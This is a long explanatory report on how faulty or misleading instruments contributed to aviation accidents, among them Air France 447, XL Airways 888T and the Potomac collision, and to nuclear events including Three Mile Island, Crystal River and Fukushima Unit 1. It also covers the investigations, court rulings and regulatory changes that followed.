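The stall warning's threshold depended on the Mach number, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack at high Mach numbers. When the blocked tubes made the Mach number read far too low, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, well above the true angle at that moment. The pilots heard a warning lasting less than a second at 2:10:10 and an even shorter one at 2:10:13, both easy to mistake for false alarms. The BEA calculates that the second should have continued until about 2:10:15 and that another should have followed two seconds later.

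The software also ignored the vanes when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. A vane needs airflow to give a meaningful reading, so this rule prevents false warnings, but it assumes that an aircraft measuring less than 60 knots is not flying. In the stall, the angle of attack passed 40 degrees and air reached the forward-facing tubes from well below, so the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. The software then marked the vanes as invalid, and the warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, with the aircraft still deep in the stall.

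From then on the warning worked backwards, sounding when the pilot lowered the nose and stopping when he raised it. Lowering the nose decreased the angle of attack and raised the measured speed, which made the vane readings valid again. The warning came back ten times, and at least twice the pilot appears to have reacted by pulling up. Silence could mean that the wing was flying normally or that the software had no usable data, and nothing in the cockpit showed which.

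This flaw probably did not cause the crash. The warning had already sounded continuously for almost a minute without effect, and the BEA judges that recovery was doubtless no longer possible by the time the warning became intermittent. The flaw did make diagnosis harder for the captain, who came in just as the warning stopped and had not seen what led up to it. The BEA recommended reviewing how the warning works at very low measured speeds, and asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack.

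### The earlier pitot events

The BEA also examined 13 earlier flights on which A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. Accident evidence usually leaves out flights that landed safely, and these 13 partly fill that gap.

The autopilot disconnected by itself on all 13 flights. On 12 of them the controls stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight, and on nine the stall warning sounded. The longest continuous loss of a speed reading was three minutes and 20 seconds, more than three times the longest loss on any display of flight 447. Yet every aircraft stayed within its safe limits, and apart from five deliberate descents the changes in height were about 1,000 feet or less.

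This evidence shows that the planned defence was not working, although it also seems to count against the crew of flight 447. The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four did not recognise the problem. On two flights the crew switched the autopilot back on while two speeds agreed but were both wrong. In December 2010 a European directive required crews to wait until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds before reconnecting it.

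The sample is also small. If each event carried the same chance of disaster, 13 safe outcomes in a row would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a chance as high as one in five. The true chance is surely far lower, but 13 flights are too few to establish that. They are not a random sample, because the BEA could study only flights with enough data.

One flight outside the 13 resembled the accident more closely than they did. In November 2003 at least two pitot tubes iced up on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose reached 13 degrees above the horizon. They then pushed forward hard in response to the stall warnings. The sequence lasted four minutes, and the aircraft's height varied by less than 600 feet.

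Airbus knew of 16 incidents between February 2005 and March 2009 in which water or ice had probably blocked at least two tubes. Nine of them happened in 2008, an increase Airbus could not explain. It classed the failure as "major", so it did not have to notify the regulator of each case. This classification was based on the assumption that crews had trained for a known procedure and would use it. The BEA criticised the fact that nobody had analysed whether they did. Airbus, the airlines and the regulators saw that aircraft had not strayed very far from their paths and concluded that the procedure was controlling the risk. Boeing had reasoned in much the same way about the 737 autothrottle in 2004.

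In September 2007 Airbus recommended a newer model of pitot tube, at first partly for its performance in severe icing. After two incidents in 2008, the French airline Air Caraïbes decided to fit the new model to all its A330s, and its director wrote to the French authorities. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviewed the question with Airbus and decided in March 2009 not to make the change compulsory. Air France began replacing its tubes on 27 April and finished the first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off with the old ones.

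All these tubes had passed certification. The official standard covered clouds of supercooled water up to 30,000 feet and down to −40°C, but the 13 flights were between 34,000 and 39,000 feet, and the air was colder than −40°C on 12 of them. Airbus's own tests also included ice crystals, but they assumed a crystal size, and no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft might meet. A gap in a test standard is a common cause of failure because it affects every tube designed to that standard.

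After the accident EASA banned the old model from these aircraft and allowed at most one of the same manufacturer's newer tubes on each, so at least two of the three tubes had to come from another manufacturer. Mixing manufacturers adds a little diversity, but every tube still measures pressure through a small hole that ice can block. Displays that estimate speed without using the tubes add more diversity, and a later section covers them.

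The BEA describes a more general weakness in the safety case, which relied on the pilots to back up the automation by first steadying the aircraft and then diagnosing the fault. But surprise made the pilots lose both control of the flight path and the ability to diagnose the problem. The BEA calls this a "common failure mode", a term usually applied to equipment. Neither co-pilot had practised the procedure or manual flying at high altitude.

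### XL Airways 888T: two frozen vanes that agreed

The speed readings on flight 447 disagreed so sharply that the computers detected the problem at once. Six months earlier, on 27 November 2008, two angle-of-attack vanes on an Airbus A320 had failed without disagreeing with each other. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease. It crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board.

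Three days before the flight, a maintenance company rinsed the aircraft with water without covering the vanes, FlightGlobal reported from the French inquiry. Water entered at least two of the three vanes and froze at cruise altitude. According to *XL AIRWAYS Germany*, an accident summary, vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving at 32,000 feet and stayed in place for the rest of the flight.

Two of the A320's three angle-of-attack vanes had frozen at an ordinary cruising angle, so their readings were plausible and agreed with each other. If both were stuck at 4 degrees while the true angle rose to 15, the median of the three readings would be 4, and a rule that rejects the outlier would reject the working vane. Either way, the computers would detect no danger of stalling. Another summary, *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, confirms that the two blocked vanes disabled the angle-of-attack protection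 in normal law.

The pilots then set out to show that this protection worked. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper from the French investigation, says they were demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. Someone checking a system allows for failure and decides beforehand when to stop. This crew kept slowing down at a fairly low altitude, past the speed at which the computers should have activated the protection. They did not know the vanes had frozen, and they had little training or experience in test flights of this kind, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

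Checking each vane against the physics of the flight would have been more useful than adding a fourth vane, which the same rinse could have soaked too. When an aircraft slows down in level flight, its angle of attack must increase, so a vane that stays still has failed, even if it agrees with another vane. Boeing's new monitors for the 737 MAX check each vane separately in a similar way.

### Air Algérie 5017: icing and engine power

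Ice can also give automation false readings through sensors that pilots rarely think about. In July 2014, Air Algérie flight 5017, an MD-83 operated by the Spanish airline Swiftair, crashed in northern Mali, killing 116 people. Investigators said it stalled in icing conditions while an anti-icing system was switched off, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Paris court finds Swiftair guilty over 2014 Mali crash that killed 116* (2026).

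The accepted explanation is that ice blocked the pressure sensors at the front of both engines. The autothrottle judges engine power from the ratio between the pressure at the back of the engine and the pressure at the front. If the front sensor reads too low, the ratio comes out too high and the autothrottle overestimates the thrust. It therefore held the power too low, while the autopilot raised the nose to maintain height and the speed fell. The autothrottle and autopilot had worked against each other in the same way at Amsterdam. Once ice had blocked both sensors, comparing one engine with the other would have shown little, because both readings were wrong in the same direction.

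### The Washington collision: an altimeter error across a helicopter type

A shared error can also affect a whole fleet. On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard. The Black Hawk's pilots were flying manually along a route with a ceiling of 200 feet, and their pressure altimeter showed 200 feet when the helicopter was nearly 100 feet higher.

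*Fatal Discrepancy* (Brotak, 2026) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tested three other Black Hawks. On the ground with the engines off, their altimeters were wrong by 29 to 45 feet, which is within the permitted tolerance. Once the rotors were turning, the altimeters read 80 to 100 feet too low. Air driven down by the rotor probably raises the pressure at the static ports, which makes the altimeter show a lower height. External fuel tanks make the effect worse. A pressure change of about 365 pascals, less than 0.4 per cent of the pressure at sea level, is enough to cause an error of 100 feet.

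Maintenance checks with the engine off would therefore pass a helicopter that misread its height in flight. A second pressure altimeter with its ports in the same place would have been wrong too. The Army knew about the error but did not mention it in the pilots' manuals. The helicopter also had a radio altimeter, which does not depend on air pressure and correctly read 278 feet. The pilots had no particular reason to look at it, and nothing indicates that the crew did.

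The altimeter was one of several causes. The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the Army's failure to warn its pilots, which Flying's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* (2026) lists alongside the position of the helicopter route and the workload of the air traffic controllers. The NTSB's full report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), opens with a list of eight safety issues that does not include altimeters.

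The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) explains that the larger problem was the helicopter route, which ran directly beneath the airliners' approach path with no procedure to keep helicopters and airliners apart. The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters and did not act on it in time. Separate radio frequencies for helicopters and airliners, blocked transmissions and limited collision-warning equipment added to the risk. Better equipment could have given the airliner's crew a first alert 59 seconds before impact. An accurate altimeter might have prevented this collision, but the route would still have been dangerous.

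The Army also had no programme to monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not notice that crews routinely flew above the route's ceiling. Such data can reveal an error that every helicopter in a fleet shares, which looks normal to each crew. The NTSB asked the Army to regularly check the accuracy of its flight data and to teach crews about altimeter errors, according to Army Times' *FAA, Army failures contributed to fatal DC air collision, report finds* (2026). It also asked for the manuals to state the total error that an otherwise airworthy altimeter can have in flight.

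### British Airways 919: a warning that may or may not have been true

On 6 July 2026 a British Airways A320 from Düsseldorf had an air data failure as it approached Heathrow. IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings* reports the early account from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). The controls changed from normal to alternate law, as they had on flight 447, and a stall warning sounded. The crew abandoned the approach, declared an urgency and worked through their checklists in a holding pattern. A second stall warning sounded at about 3,000 feet on the next approach. The crew made what the AAIB called a "potentially abrupt recovery manoeuvre", descended to about 2,200 feet, declared a mayday and landed without injuries.

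An unnamed source told the press that the aircraft really stalled, but the AAIB has not confirmed this. It had not established whether the fault was in the sensors, the computers or somewhere else, so nobody can yet say whether the warnings were correct.

The crew had seconds to decide whether the stall warning was true. After an air data failure, the stall warning relies on the same system that has just failed. Ignoring a true warning at 3,000 feet could be fatal, but the crew lost 800 feet close to the ground by obeying a false one. Pilots train to respond to every stall warning, which is the safer choice in most circumstances. Responding to a false warning still loses height and takes up attention that the crew may need.

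### Who has to act on a known sensor fault

Investigators in these cases mostly avoid questions of blame, and the BEA's report on flight 447 explicitly excludes them. French criminal courts have since considered them.

A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter in 2023. Prosecutors had asked it to drop the charges but then appealed. After a trial from September to December 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the verdict in May 2026 and convicted both companies, Daily Sabah reported. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. The court found that Airbus had underestimated the problem with the pitot tubes and had not properly informed the airlines' crews, and that Air France had neither trained its pilots for icing of the tubes nor informed them well enough. Air France's lawyer had told the court that the airline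 could have provided high-altitude training but had sincerely believed it was unnecessary.

The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's findings, which also include the pilots' handling of the aircraft and EASA's decision to leave the new tubes optional. The difference arises partly because a criminal court decides whether the defendants are guilty, while an investigator looks for anything that might prevent the next accident. The court and the BEA largely agree that Airbus and Air France knew the tubes could ice up, relied on a procedure to make this safe, and did not make sure that crews could carry it out.

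On 28 September 2026 a Paris court convicted Swiftair of corporate manslaughter over the Air Algérie crash and imposed the same maximum fine. According to the Dominican Republic Post, the court found negligence in the airline's training for icy conditions. The captain had not completed an adequate proficiency check, and the crew had not flown the refresher flights they needed after a period of inactivity. Swiftair said it had followed the safety regulations and that the trial should not have been held, since a Spanish court had already dismissed the case. The airline had ten days to appeal.

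The Air France ruling sets a more demanding standard than the Swiftair case, in which the crew had missed training that was already compulsory. The BEA found that the flight 447 co-pilots' training met the regulations. The appeal court still convicted Air France, because the airline had not gone beyond those regulations once it knew about the fault.

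## Accident reports: reactor instruments that misled operators

After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, US investigators found that the nuclear industry had also failed to prepare crews for a known fault. President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, and its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) is still the best-known account. The report is detailed partly by luck, because Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, had fitted a data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it, although the NRC did not require one.

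Reactor accidents are too few to show how often instruments mislead operators. But the NRC also collects reports of less serious events in which a plant lost some of its instruments and the crew coped, so disasters make up less of the nuclear record than of the aviation record.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor coolant warmed and expanded, and its pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi), 100 above normal. The relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened as designed, and the reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the pumps stopped. Five seconds later the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

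A lamp on the control panel went out when the valve lost the electric power that opened it, and the operators took the dark lamp to mean that the valve had closed. The plant's owner had added the lamp after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, but wired it to the signal sent to the valve instead of to a sensor that detected the valve's position.

The operators had no gauge for the water in the reactor vessel, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, which normally follows the amount of water in the loop. A leak at the top of the pressuriser makes that level misleading. As steam escapes, the steam cushion that holds the water down weakens, and water from the loop rises into the pressuriser even though the loop as a whole is losing water. Five and a half minutes into the accident, the pressure was so low that the coolant began to boil. Steam takes up far more room than the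 water it comes from, so bubbles in the loop pushed still more water into the pressuriser.

Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure had automatically started emergency pumps that injected about 1,000 gallons a minute. But the operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely with water, known as "going solid", because without a steam cushion, small changes in volume cause large swings in pressure. Edward Frederick, an operator, saw the water level climbing, stopped one pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute. The crew then began draining water from the loop. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the pumps had kept running.

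Several readings pointed to the leak, and the crew either missed their meaning or had an innocent explanation for them.

| Reading | How the crew took it | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Valve lamp out | Relief valve closed | The valve had lost power but stayed open |
| Pressuriser level high | Too much water in the loop | Steam in the loop was pushing water into the pressuriser |
| Hot pipe behind the relief valve | Heat left from the valve's brief opening | Coolant was still flowing through it |
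| Water in the reactor building's sump, 4:11 a.m. | Unknown source | The relief valve's drain tank had overflowed |
| High neutron count, 4:20 a.m. | No significance | Steam had displaced water around the fuel |
| Main coolant pumps shaking, about 5 a.m. | A danger to the pumps | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

The pressure was falling while the temperature held steady, which was probably the best evidence that the coolant was about to turn to steam, because water boils at a lower temperature as its pressure drops. The control room displayed both readings, but the Kemeny Commission found that nothing combined them.

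More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, another operator, told the Commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. The alarms had long been losing their meaning because, according to one shift supervisor, at least 52 were always lit in the control room. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind and at one point jammed. Some key indicators, including the gauges for the drain tank, were on the back of the control panel.

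A small leak had also made the temperature of the pipe behind the relief valve an unreliable sign of whether the valve was open. Under one procedure, operators were to close a backup valve, called the block valve, when the pipe reached 130°F. Another procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve. The pipe had been above 130°F for weeks, and the crew was used to seeing it near 200°F. The shift supervisor remembered readings of around 230°F during the accident, but the recorded temperature reached 285°F. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that the plant would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

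The crew turned off the last of the main coolant pumps at 5:41, which stopped the forced flow through the core. Somebody closed the block valve at 6:22, though witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. By 6:48 as much as two thirds of the core was above the water. The operators did not restart strong injection until nearly an hour after the valve was closed, and they kept it up for only 18 minutes.

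Later that day, staff also disbelieved correct readings. The plant had thermocouples (electrical thermometers) at the top of the core, but its computer printed question marks for any temperature above 700°F. Technicians measured the signals by hand and found some above 2,000°F and others far lower, and managers distrusted the whole set. In the early afternoon, hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in the reactor building, and a recorder showed the pressure jump by 28 psi. Staff thought the spike might be an instrument fault and attributed the noise to a slamming ventilation damper.

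### Davis-Besse and the warnings that went nowhere

A relief valve had stuck open in the same way on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency injection, apparently because of the rising level. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been at 9 per cent power, so its fuel gave off little decay heat, and the event did no serious harm.

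Three people identified the danger before the Three Mile Island accident, but nobody passed the warning to the plants that needed it. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote an internal memorandum urging the company to send operators clear instructions. He warned that if the event he described had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that it would have uncovered the core. An NRC official pointed out the danger in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which was building plants of its own, analysed the combination of rising water level and falling pressure, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply to him.

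The Belfer Center's *Public Policy Recommendations from the Control Room of the Three Mile Island* (2019) compares this with the 737 MAX, where an earlier crew had survived the fault on the Lion Air aircraft that later crashed. In both cases, the earlier crew's success did little to warn others.

### Operator error and the Kemeny Commission's reply

Other investigators concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause of the accident. The Kemeny Commission partly agreed. It accepted that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency pumps on, and it called inappropriate operator action the major factor that made the accident serious. But it also asked why licensed operators had turned the pumps down. It blamed shallow training, confusing procedures, the failure to pass on earlier lessons and a control room not designed for accidents. It found the same misunderstanding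 inside the NRC, the utility and its suppliers.

The NRC hired the Essex Corporation, a human factors firm, to study the control room. For *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) built a full-scale mock-up from 280 photographs of the control panels and had the crew walk through their actions during the first 150 minutes of the accident. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels. They spent only 5 per cent of their training time on simulators, yet the training programme fully met government standards.

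Malone and colleagues attributed the errors to the equipment, the presentation of information, the procedures and the training, rather than to deficiencies in the operators. Their conclusion is stronger than the Commission's, although they said they fully agreed with the Commission. Counting poor labels and hidden dials can establish that a control room was bad, but not which defects changed what the crew did.

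Whether operator error explains the accident at Three Mile Island depends partly on whether another crew would have acted differently. A crew at Davis-Besse also reduced the injection, and two engineers and a regulator foresaw that others might. Senior staff who joined the control room at Three Mile Island were slow to recognise the damage to the core. This is good evidence that the mistake with the pumps reflected a problem across the industry, not just in one shift. The evidence that the failure to find the leak was an industry-wide problem is weaker, because the Davis-Besse crew closed the block valve in 20 minutes, and the crew at Three Mile Island had a written procedure that, if followed, would have led them to close it weeks before the accident.

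The Commission called an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable". Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at Babcock & Wilcox plants without melting a core, so the risk from any single event was fairly low. But a 1974 safety study had estimated that such accidents were likely enough that one should be expected within the 400 reactor-years US plants had already run.

### How the lessons became rules

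The NRC had issued about 80 new requirements by April 1980, according to a memo from its policy office, *OPE Evaluation of the Impact of Post TMI-2 NRC Requirements* (Hanrahan, 1980). The agency issued a larger set that November as NUREG-0737.

Plants had to install a relief valve indicator that depended on the valve itself, using either a position sensor or a flow detector in the pipe downstream. A flow detector gives evidence of a leak even if the valve's stem has moved correctly.

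The subcooling margin supplied the missing combination of pressure and temperature. It is the boiling point of water at the measured pressure minus the measured temperature. At 2,155 psi water boils at about 648°F, so coolant at 580°F has a margin of 68 degrees. At 1,500 psi the boiling point is about 597°F and the margin is 17 degrees. A meter calculates the margin continuously, and a margin of zero means the coolant can boil. A crew can use the meter without knowing where the leak is, or whether there is one.

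If the water boils, operators need to know how much still covers the fuel. The NRC required core-exit thermocouples that keep working at the temperatures of an overheating core, and pressurised-water reactors gained instruments that measure the water level in the vessel. One design measures the pressure difference between the top and bottom of the vessel. Another uses heated thermocouples, which get hotter in steam than in water. Both can give wrong readings when the flow is turbulent, and the core-exit thermocouples provide an independent check.

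Regulatory Guide 1.97, which the NRC revised in December 1980, lists the quantities that operators must be able to follow during an accident. It covers the range of each instrument and the conditions it has to survive, because the gauges at Three Mile Island had gone off-scale. For the most important quantities, it calls for redundant channels with reliable power. If two channels disagree and the disagreement could lead operators to defeat a safety function, the plant should supply further information, such as a third channel or a different kind of measurement, so that they can work out the true condition.

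A safety parameter display gathers the main readings on one screen, so a crew can see whether the reactor is shut down, cooled and contained without walking along the panels. Control room reviews dealt with labels, alarms and instruments that operators could not see.

The change to the procedures probably affected operators most. The older procedures were organised by event, so a crew had to diagnose what had happened before it could choose the right page. At Three Mile Island the crew thought it was handling an ordinary turbine shutdown. Symptom-based procedures start from the readings. If the subcooling margin disappears, operators start or continue injection whatever the cause. In Westinghouse plants, operators take the most urgent cooling actions when the core exit reaches 1,200°F, again without needing a diagnosis. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-54* (1992) describes pressurised-water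 crews checking the vessel level, the subcooling and whether pressure is stable or rising before they stop emergency injection. The pressuriser level, which misled Frederick, is no longer the main criterion.

These procedures still depend on instruments, and crews may have to decide which of two conflicting symptoms to believe. The section on simulator experiments covers how well crews do this.

Some of the new rules had drawbacks. The NRC told owners of Babcock & Wilcox plants to reverse two settings so that rising pressure would shut the reactor down before it opened the relief valve. It also required a reactor shutdown whenever the turbine tripped. Both rules gave the valve fewer chances to stick, but Hanrahan reported that reactor shutdowns after turbine trips rose substantially. He wanted the NRC to reconsider, since shutdown systems are meant to be a last defence. Operators also received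 contradictory orders. A bulletin after the accident told them to keep at least two main coolant pumps running when emergency injection started, and another in July 1979 told them to stop all the pumps immediately.

### When the instruments lost power

In Babcock & Wilcox reactors, a single automatic system adjusted the control rods, feedwater and turbine together. It took its signals from ordinary plant instruments, and one electrical fault could corrupt many of those signals at once (a common-cause failure). Channels that lost power could keep giving plausible readings.

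On 20 March 1978 an operator at Rancho Seco, in California, dropped a light bulb into an open push-button fitting while replacing it. The NRC's *Reactor Cooldown Rate Exceeds Limit Following Reactor Trip at Rancho Seco* describes how the bulb caused a short circuit that cut power to a group of instruments, and about two thirds of the signals from the plant's ordinary instruments became wrong. In response, the control system cut the feedwater to zero, and the reactor shut down on high pressure. An auxiliary pump started, but its valves stayed closed because the level signal falsely showed water in the steam generators, which boiled dry within nine minutes.

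Then the false level signal for one steam generator drifted below the low-level setting, and the control system opened the valve. The sudden cooling lowered the reactor pressure enough to trigger safety systems that filled both steam generators. The operators had no reliable instruments for judging when to stop the water, so they kept it flowing for the 70 minutes it took to restore power. The coolant temperature fell to 285°F at 300 degrees an hour. Rapid cooling is itself dangerous because it strains the steel vessel while the vessel is under pressure.

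*Non-Nuclear Instrumentation Power Supply and Auxiliary Feedwater Initiation* (1978), an NRC note written a month after the event, recorded that the operator had not had enough working instruments. The water returned because a wrong signal happened to drift in the helpful direction. The NRC reviewed the event again in 1980 and concluded that if it had gone slightly differently, the core could have been damaged without any further failure.

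The fault recurred at Oconee in South Carolina on 10 November 1979. The NRC's *Loss of Non-Class-1-E Instrumentation and Control Power System Bus During Operation* (1979) asked plant owners to review what would happen if instrument power failed. They had not finished acting on it when Crystal River in Florida, running at full power, lost part of its instrument power supply on 26 February 1980.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-10* (1980) gives the sequence second by second. Three temperature signals moved to 570°F. The signal for water entering the reactor was then 13 degrees above its normal reading. The average temperature signal was too low, so the control system withdrew control rods to raise reactor power, which reached 103 per cent before a limit stopped it. The signal for water leaving the reactor was also too low, and this, together with a false low flow signal, made the control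 system cut the feedwater almost to zero. The loss of electrical power that caused the false signals also opened the relief valve and kept it open. The control system responded normally to every signal it received.

The operators closed the block valve two minutes and 29 seconds into the event, after an alarm for high water in the relief valve's drain tank. At Three Mile Island this had taken more than two hours. When the emergency pumps started, the operators kept them at full flow because they had too little trustworthy information to justify stopping them. That filled the pressuriser, which the crew at Three Mile Island had feared, and about 43,000 gallons of water ended up in the reactor building. The core stayed cool, although the subcooling margin briefly fell to 8 degrees. Power came back after about 20 minutes, and the crew waited until the core-exit thermocouples and other readings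 met the conditions for reducing the flow.

Hanrahan credited the new training and procedures, and his comparison of the two accidents supports him. However, the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the news about Three Mile Island. Any operator at a Babcock & Wilcox plant in 1980 knew what had happened there and would have suspected an open relief valve early.

The short circuit came from an electronic card that the plant had installed for one of its new subcooling meters. A technician had to fit the card without seeing the connector, and it went in at a slight angle. About two weeks later a pin touched a grounded bolt head. Hanrahan blamed the pace of the new requirements, which had left too little time for careful engineering, and noted that nobody had analysed their combined effect. The new meters still helped, because the operators could use the four that worked.

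The NRC reported that in one of the later power losses at Rancho Seco and Crystal River, the operators immediately recognised the false readings and used a redundant set of instruments with a separate power supply. *Loss of integrated control system power and overcooling transient at Rancho Seco* describes another event, on 26 December 1985, when the control system lost power and the reactor cooled rapidly for 26 minutes. Being able to tell good readings from bad was of limited use to the crew while the automation was still moving valves without valid inputs.

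### Gas in the water-level gauges

A boiling-water reactor turns water to steam in the reactor vessel and sends the steam directly to the turbine. The vessel therefore has a water level in normal operation, which the plant uses to control feedwater and start emergency systems. Many steps in the emergency procedures also depend on this level, according to the NRC's *Reactor Vessel Water Level Instrumentation in BWRs* (1984).

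The gauge compares two columns of water. As the NRC explains, a reference column, or reference leg, connects to the steam space at the top of the vessel, where a chamber condenses steam to keep the column full. A second line connects to the water lower down, and a transmitter measures the pressure difference between the two. Ignoring differences in density, the water level is h = H − Δp/(ρg), where H is the height of the reference column, Δp the pressure difference, ρ the density of water and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula is correct only if H stays constant. If three feet of water leave the reference column, Δp falls by the same three feet and the gauge reads three feet too high, which is dangerous because the vessel holds less water than the gauge shows.

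Extra transmitters on the same reference column do not protect against a failure of that column. The NRC's *Issue 101 BWR Water Level Redundancy* explains that if the column breaks, the water in it flashes to steam and every channel connected to it reads high. Voting among the channels, such as the two-out-of-four logic used for reactor shutdown, would count each of these wrong readings as a separate vote. A typical plant has two columns, and a break in one combined with a single failure connected with the other could defeat the safety systems.

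Dissolved gas can empty a column without any break. Hydrogen and oxygen, which radiation produces by splitting water, collect in the condensing chamber and dissolve in the column over months of operation. When the pressure drops, the gas comes out of solution and pushes water out of the column. Paul Blanch, an engineer in the industry, raised the problem, and the NRC later credited him for it. In July 1992 the owner of Millstone Unit 1, in Connecticut, estimated that the resulting error could reach 15 to 20 feet. The boiling-water reactor owners' group answered that it would not exceed four inches if plants installed the columns as recommended.

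The NRC's *Resolution of the Issues Related to Reactor Vessel Water Level Instrumentation*, a letter sent to these plants in August 1992, accepted that they could keep running for the time being. The NRC reasoned that significant errors would appear only after the pressure dropped abruptly below 450 psi, by which time the emergency systems would have started. It also reasoned that the channels would probably disagree and alert the crew, because the columns held different amounts of gas. If operators could not tell the level, their procedures called for flooding the vessel.

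Five months later, operators at the WNP-2 plant in Washington State saw a 32-inch level error during an ordinary, gradual cooldown, and it took about two hours to disappear. The NRC's *Bulletin 93-03* (1993) called the problem "real and not theoretical" and withdrew part of the earlier reassurance. During cooldown, a misaligned valve can drain the vessel, and the automatic closure that would stop the leak depends on the same level signals. If several instruments had large errors, the closure would not happen. In the worst case the owners' group examined, the core could reach 2,000°F in 16 minutes without any make-up water.

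The NRC asked the plants for hardware changes. Many installed a backfill system, which feeds a trickle of water into the reference column so that gas cannot build up. Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, had made its modification by August, according to the NRC (1993). The change led to smaller problems. The NRC reported that a technician working on the new system at the Perry plant in Ohio opened the wrong valve and let air into a reference column, which disabled the instruments for one of the emergency pumps.

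Gas could also make the pressuriser gauge in pressurised-water reactors misread by about 40 per cent of full scale after a rapid loss of pressure. The NRC considered this much less serious because, under procedures introduced after 1979, those crews no longer relied on that gauge to decide when to stop injection. Boiling-water crews had no comparable second measurement of the water covering the fuel. The NRC had considered core-exit thermocouples there in the early 1980s, but did not insist on them after industry analysts argued that the water level was a conclusive sign of adequate cooling and that better level gauges and procedures would be enough.

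### Fukushima Unit 1

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off both mains and battery power at Unit 1, a boiling-water reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The operators lost all ability to monitor or control the main cooling functions. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes how they used car batteries to power sensors.

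Unit 1 had a cooling system called the isolation condenser, which needs no pumps. When its controls lost power, they signalled the valves to close, as they would for a broken pipe. This design is fail-safe for a pipe break, but here it shut off cooling that the reactor needed. The valve lamps were dark, so the operators could not see what had happened, and managers in the emergency centre still believed the condenser was working.

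At 9:19 p.m. workers got the water-level gauge running, and it showed water about 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. The plant's owner, TEPCO, later calculated that the water had fallen below the top of the fuel at around 6 p.m. and that fuel damage had begun within an hour. Heat in the containment had boiled water out of the reference column, so the gauge read too high, as in the American notices. Radiation in the reactor building was already rising that night, and by 10 p.m. the manager had barred entry. The radiation was a sign of fuel damage even though the gauge showed the fuel covered, and people took some hours to accept that the radiation was the better guide.

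In May, technicians recalibrated the gauge and found the water more than five metres below the top of the fuel, which is about four metres tall. For weeks, the gauge had shown a steady level partway down the fuel when the vessel held almost no water around the original core.

An accurate water-level gauge would not have saved Unit 1, because the core was probably already damaged by the time anyone could read one. It might have changed what people did next, including the order in which they dealt with the reactors. The faulty gauge's contribution is hard to separate from the loss of power, the dark valve lamps and the mistaken belief about the condenser, and the Japanese investigators named all of these. The advice to flood the vessel when the water level is uncertain did not help, because the reading looked certain and there was no working pump.

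### The rules in 2026

US reactors operating in 2026 still have the equipment and procedures introduced after the Three Mile Island accident. Pressurised-water plants have subcooling monitors, core-exit thermocouples and vessel-level instruments, and all plants have direct valve indication, a safety parameter display and symptom-based procedures. The NRC imposed most of these requirements on existing plants through orders, and they became part of the plants' licences. Section 50.34(f) of the NRC's regulations lists the same items for new designs. The current version of Regulatory Guide 1.97, the fifth revision from 2019, endorses an engineering standard in place of the old fixed list of quantities to monitor.

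Each plant's legally binding technical specifications limit how long it may run with accident-monitoring channels out of service. The limit is usually 30 days for one required channel and seven days if two channels measuring the same quantity have failed. The difference reflects the value of comparing channels.

The Fukushima accident led to few new instrument requirements in the United States. NRC staff studied whether reactors and containments needed instruments that would survive a severe accident, but the agency closed the question in 2016 without adding a requirement. A 2019 rule requires plants to have equipment and plans for a long loss of all normal power, and a reliable way to read the water level in spent-fuel pools remotely. American boiling-water reactors are still not required to have core-exit thermocouples.

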